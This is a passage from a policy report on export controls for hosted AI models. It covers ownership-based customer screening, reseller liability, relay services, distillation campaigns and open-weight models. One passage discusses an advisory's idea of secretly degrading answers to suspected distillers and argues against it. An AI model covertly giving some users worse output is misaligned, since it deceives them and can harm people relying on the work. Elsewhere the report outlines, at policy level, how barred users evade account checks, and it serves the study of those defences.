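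BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and extended the suspension in November 2026. While the rule is suspended, a subsidiary that is legally separate from its listed parent does not automatically face the parent's licence requirements, although an exporter that ignores the connection is taking a risk.

The two tests would often give different results. If a Chinese retailer that is on no list owned all of a Singapore firm, Anthropic would refuse the firm but BIS would not object. Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. If it owned exactly half of a German joint venture, BIS's rule would cover the venture once the rule was back in force, but the stake would not meet Anthropic's majority threshold. Anthropic could still refuse the venture if Z.AI controlled it in some other way.

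Restoring BIS's ownership rule would help less with hosted models than with chips, because the rule determines which customers need a licence but not whether answering their prompts is an export. Anthropic's ban on customers based on their ownership avoids that question, since a company can choose its customers by contract. Both rules depend on ownership records, which may be private or out of date. An owner can also reduce its stake to 49% and keep control through an agreement that doesn't appear in any register.

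### Liability when an intermediary lies

A reseller that deceives a provider to evade a licence requirement violates the EAR, which forbids causing a violation or acting to evade the rules. Whether the provider is also liable depends largely on how the requirement is written.

Some requirements, such as the usual rule on exports to military-intelligence users and the ban on supporting them, apply only if the exporter has "knowledge". BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lets a seller rely on what a buyer says unless there are red flags, which are circumstances that suggest an improper use or destination. The red flags it lists include a buyer who won't discuss how it will use a product, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller who notices a red flag must look into it and, if doubt remains, hold the sale or go to BIS. Sellers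 must not discourage customers from volunteering awkward facts.

The examples were written for goods, but they adapt fairly easily. An account whose only apparent business is forwarding other people's prompts resembles the freight forwarder. It is less clear what counts as a red flag when software generates flags by the million. In the earlier example of a check run on every account, fewer than one flagged account in a hundred was prohibited, so a flag alone falls far short of knowledge. A provider that stopped monitoring its users for fear of giving BIS more warnings to cite against it would be no safer, because officials may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Specific information from outside is harder to dismiss. Team Cymru gave the affected providers its list of relay addresses, and a provider that did not act on it would struggle to claim later that it had been deceived.

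Other requirements apply whatever the exporter knows. The June 2026 letter, for example, required a licence for any foreign person, with no exception for one who lied. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and in 2025 the maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. It would probably be lenient with a provider that had careful checks and reported the problem, but it doesn't have to be. Criminal liability requires wilfulness, so a provider that was honestly deceived should be safe from prosecution. All of this assumes that an export took place.

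Contracts can divide the cost of these risks. A provider can require an authorised reseller to screen its customers, pass on the same limits to them, keep records, allow audits and pay for losses caused by its failures. None of this binds BIS, which can still pursue the provider as the exporter. The promise to pay also protects the provider only if the reseller can be found and has the money. A large cloud company can pay compensation, but Zhang and colleagues found that people without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services, and that four of the services had closed before the paper was finished.

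### Making evasion harder

Legal duties on resellers have the same weakness. They would make cloud companies and established aggregators more careful, which would help because some barred users go through them. But the relays already violate the providers' terms and would ignore another rule. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to go after the relays. It can act against suppliers and payment channels within its reach, but a seller in Beijing who takes yuan has little to fear from an American court. Chinese officials could do more, since Zhang and colleagues say that these sellers also break China's rules on AI services.

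Monitoring usage is more promising because it doesn't depend on documents. The September advisory recommends looking for subscribers who use far more than they pay for, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. Some honest developers who run coding agents all day will show similar patterns, so a provider needs to combine these signals with others before it closes an account.

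The agencies also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This is a bad idea unless the provider is nearly certain that the customer is distilling its model. A mistaken refusal is annoying, but a hospital programmer who unknowingly receives slightly worse code may deploy it. The advisory also says that advanced campaigns include checks of answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

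Providers need to share information because a campaign may spread its requests over several developers and cloud platforms, each of which sees only a small part. Anthropic says that other companies' observations helped it confirm some attributions. Lists of relay addresses go out of date quickly, though, and some of the relay software's sponsors sell proxies that route traffic through home internet connections, so blocking an address may cut off an innocent household. Patterns of prompts and payments probably stay useful for longer, but providers would have to share them without revealing customers' conversations to competitors.

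There is some evidence that accounts have become harder to get. According to Techzine, Google found that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. Growing demand could also have raised the price, and relays were still offering discounts of more than 90% in mid-2026.

### Whether open-weight models make evasion unnecessary

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with no account, no identity check and no provider reading the prompts. If such a model is good enough, a barred user doesn't need an intermediary, and screening mostly burdens honest customers. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had hacked. The group ran the model on its victims' computers and sent nothing to a commercial provider that could have reported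 it.

The models are also close to the best American ones. Dagher writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 "pulled within reach" of them over the summer. The security specialists who protested against the June order estimate that Chinese models are months behind.

Defenders of access limits can reply that a few months matter when each new generation of models is much better at finding software flaws. They can also cite the relays and the distillation campaigns as evidence that people in China still want American models. The relays are the weaker evidence, because a stolen Claude account at a tenth of the official price may simply be cheaper than renting chips to run an open model. The September advisory says that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, a company with one of the best open-weight models still thought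 a hosted American model worth copying.

This also means the objection that evasion is unnecessary partly depends on evasion. If distillation helps open-weight models keep up, blocking it would leave them further behind. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a version of this argument in an April memo, suggesting that distilled abilities may not hold up as detection improves. Nobody has shown how much further behind the models would be, and Chinese laboratories also have their own researchers and data. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its open-weight models, which could also widen the gap.

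Account checks prevent very little when someone wants a model for everyday uses or for attacks that an existing open model can already support. They matter much more for abilities that only the newest hosted models have. Even then, they only delay access until someone releases the weights of a comparable model, and the provider can't withdraw those weights once they are public.
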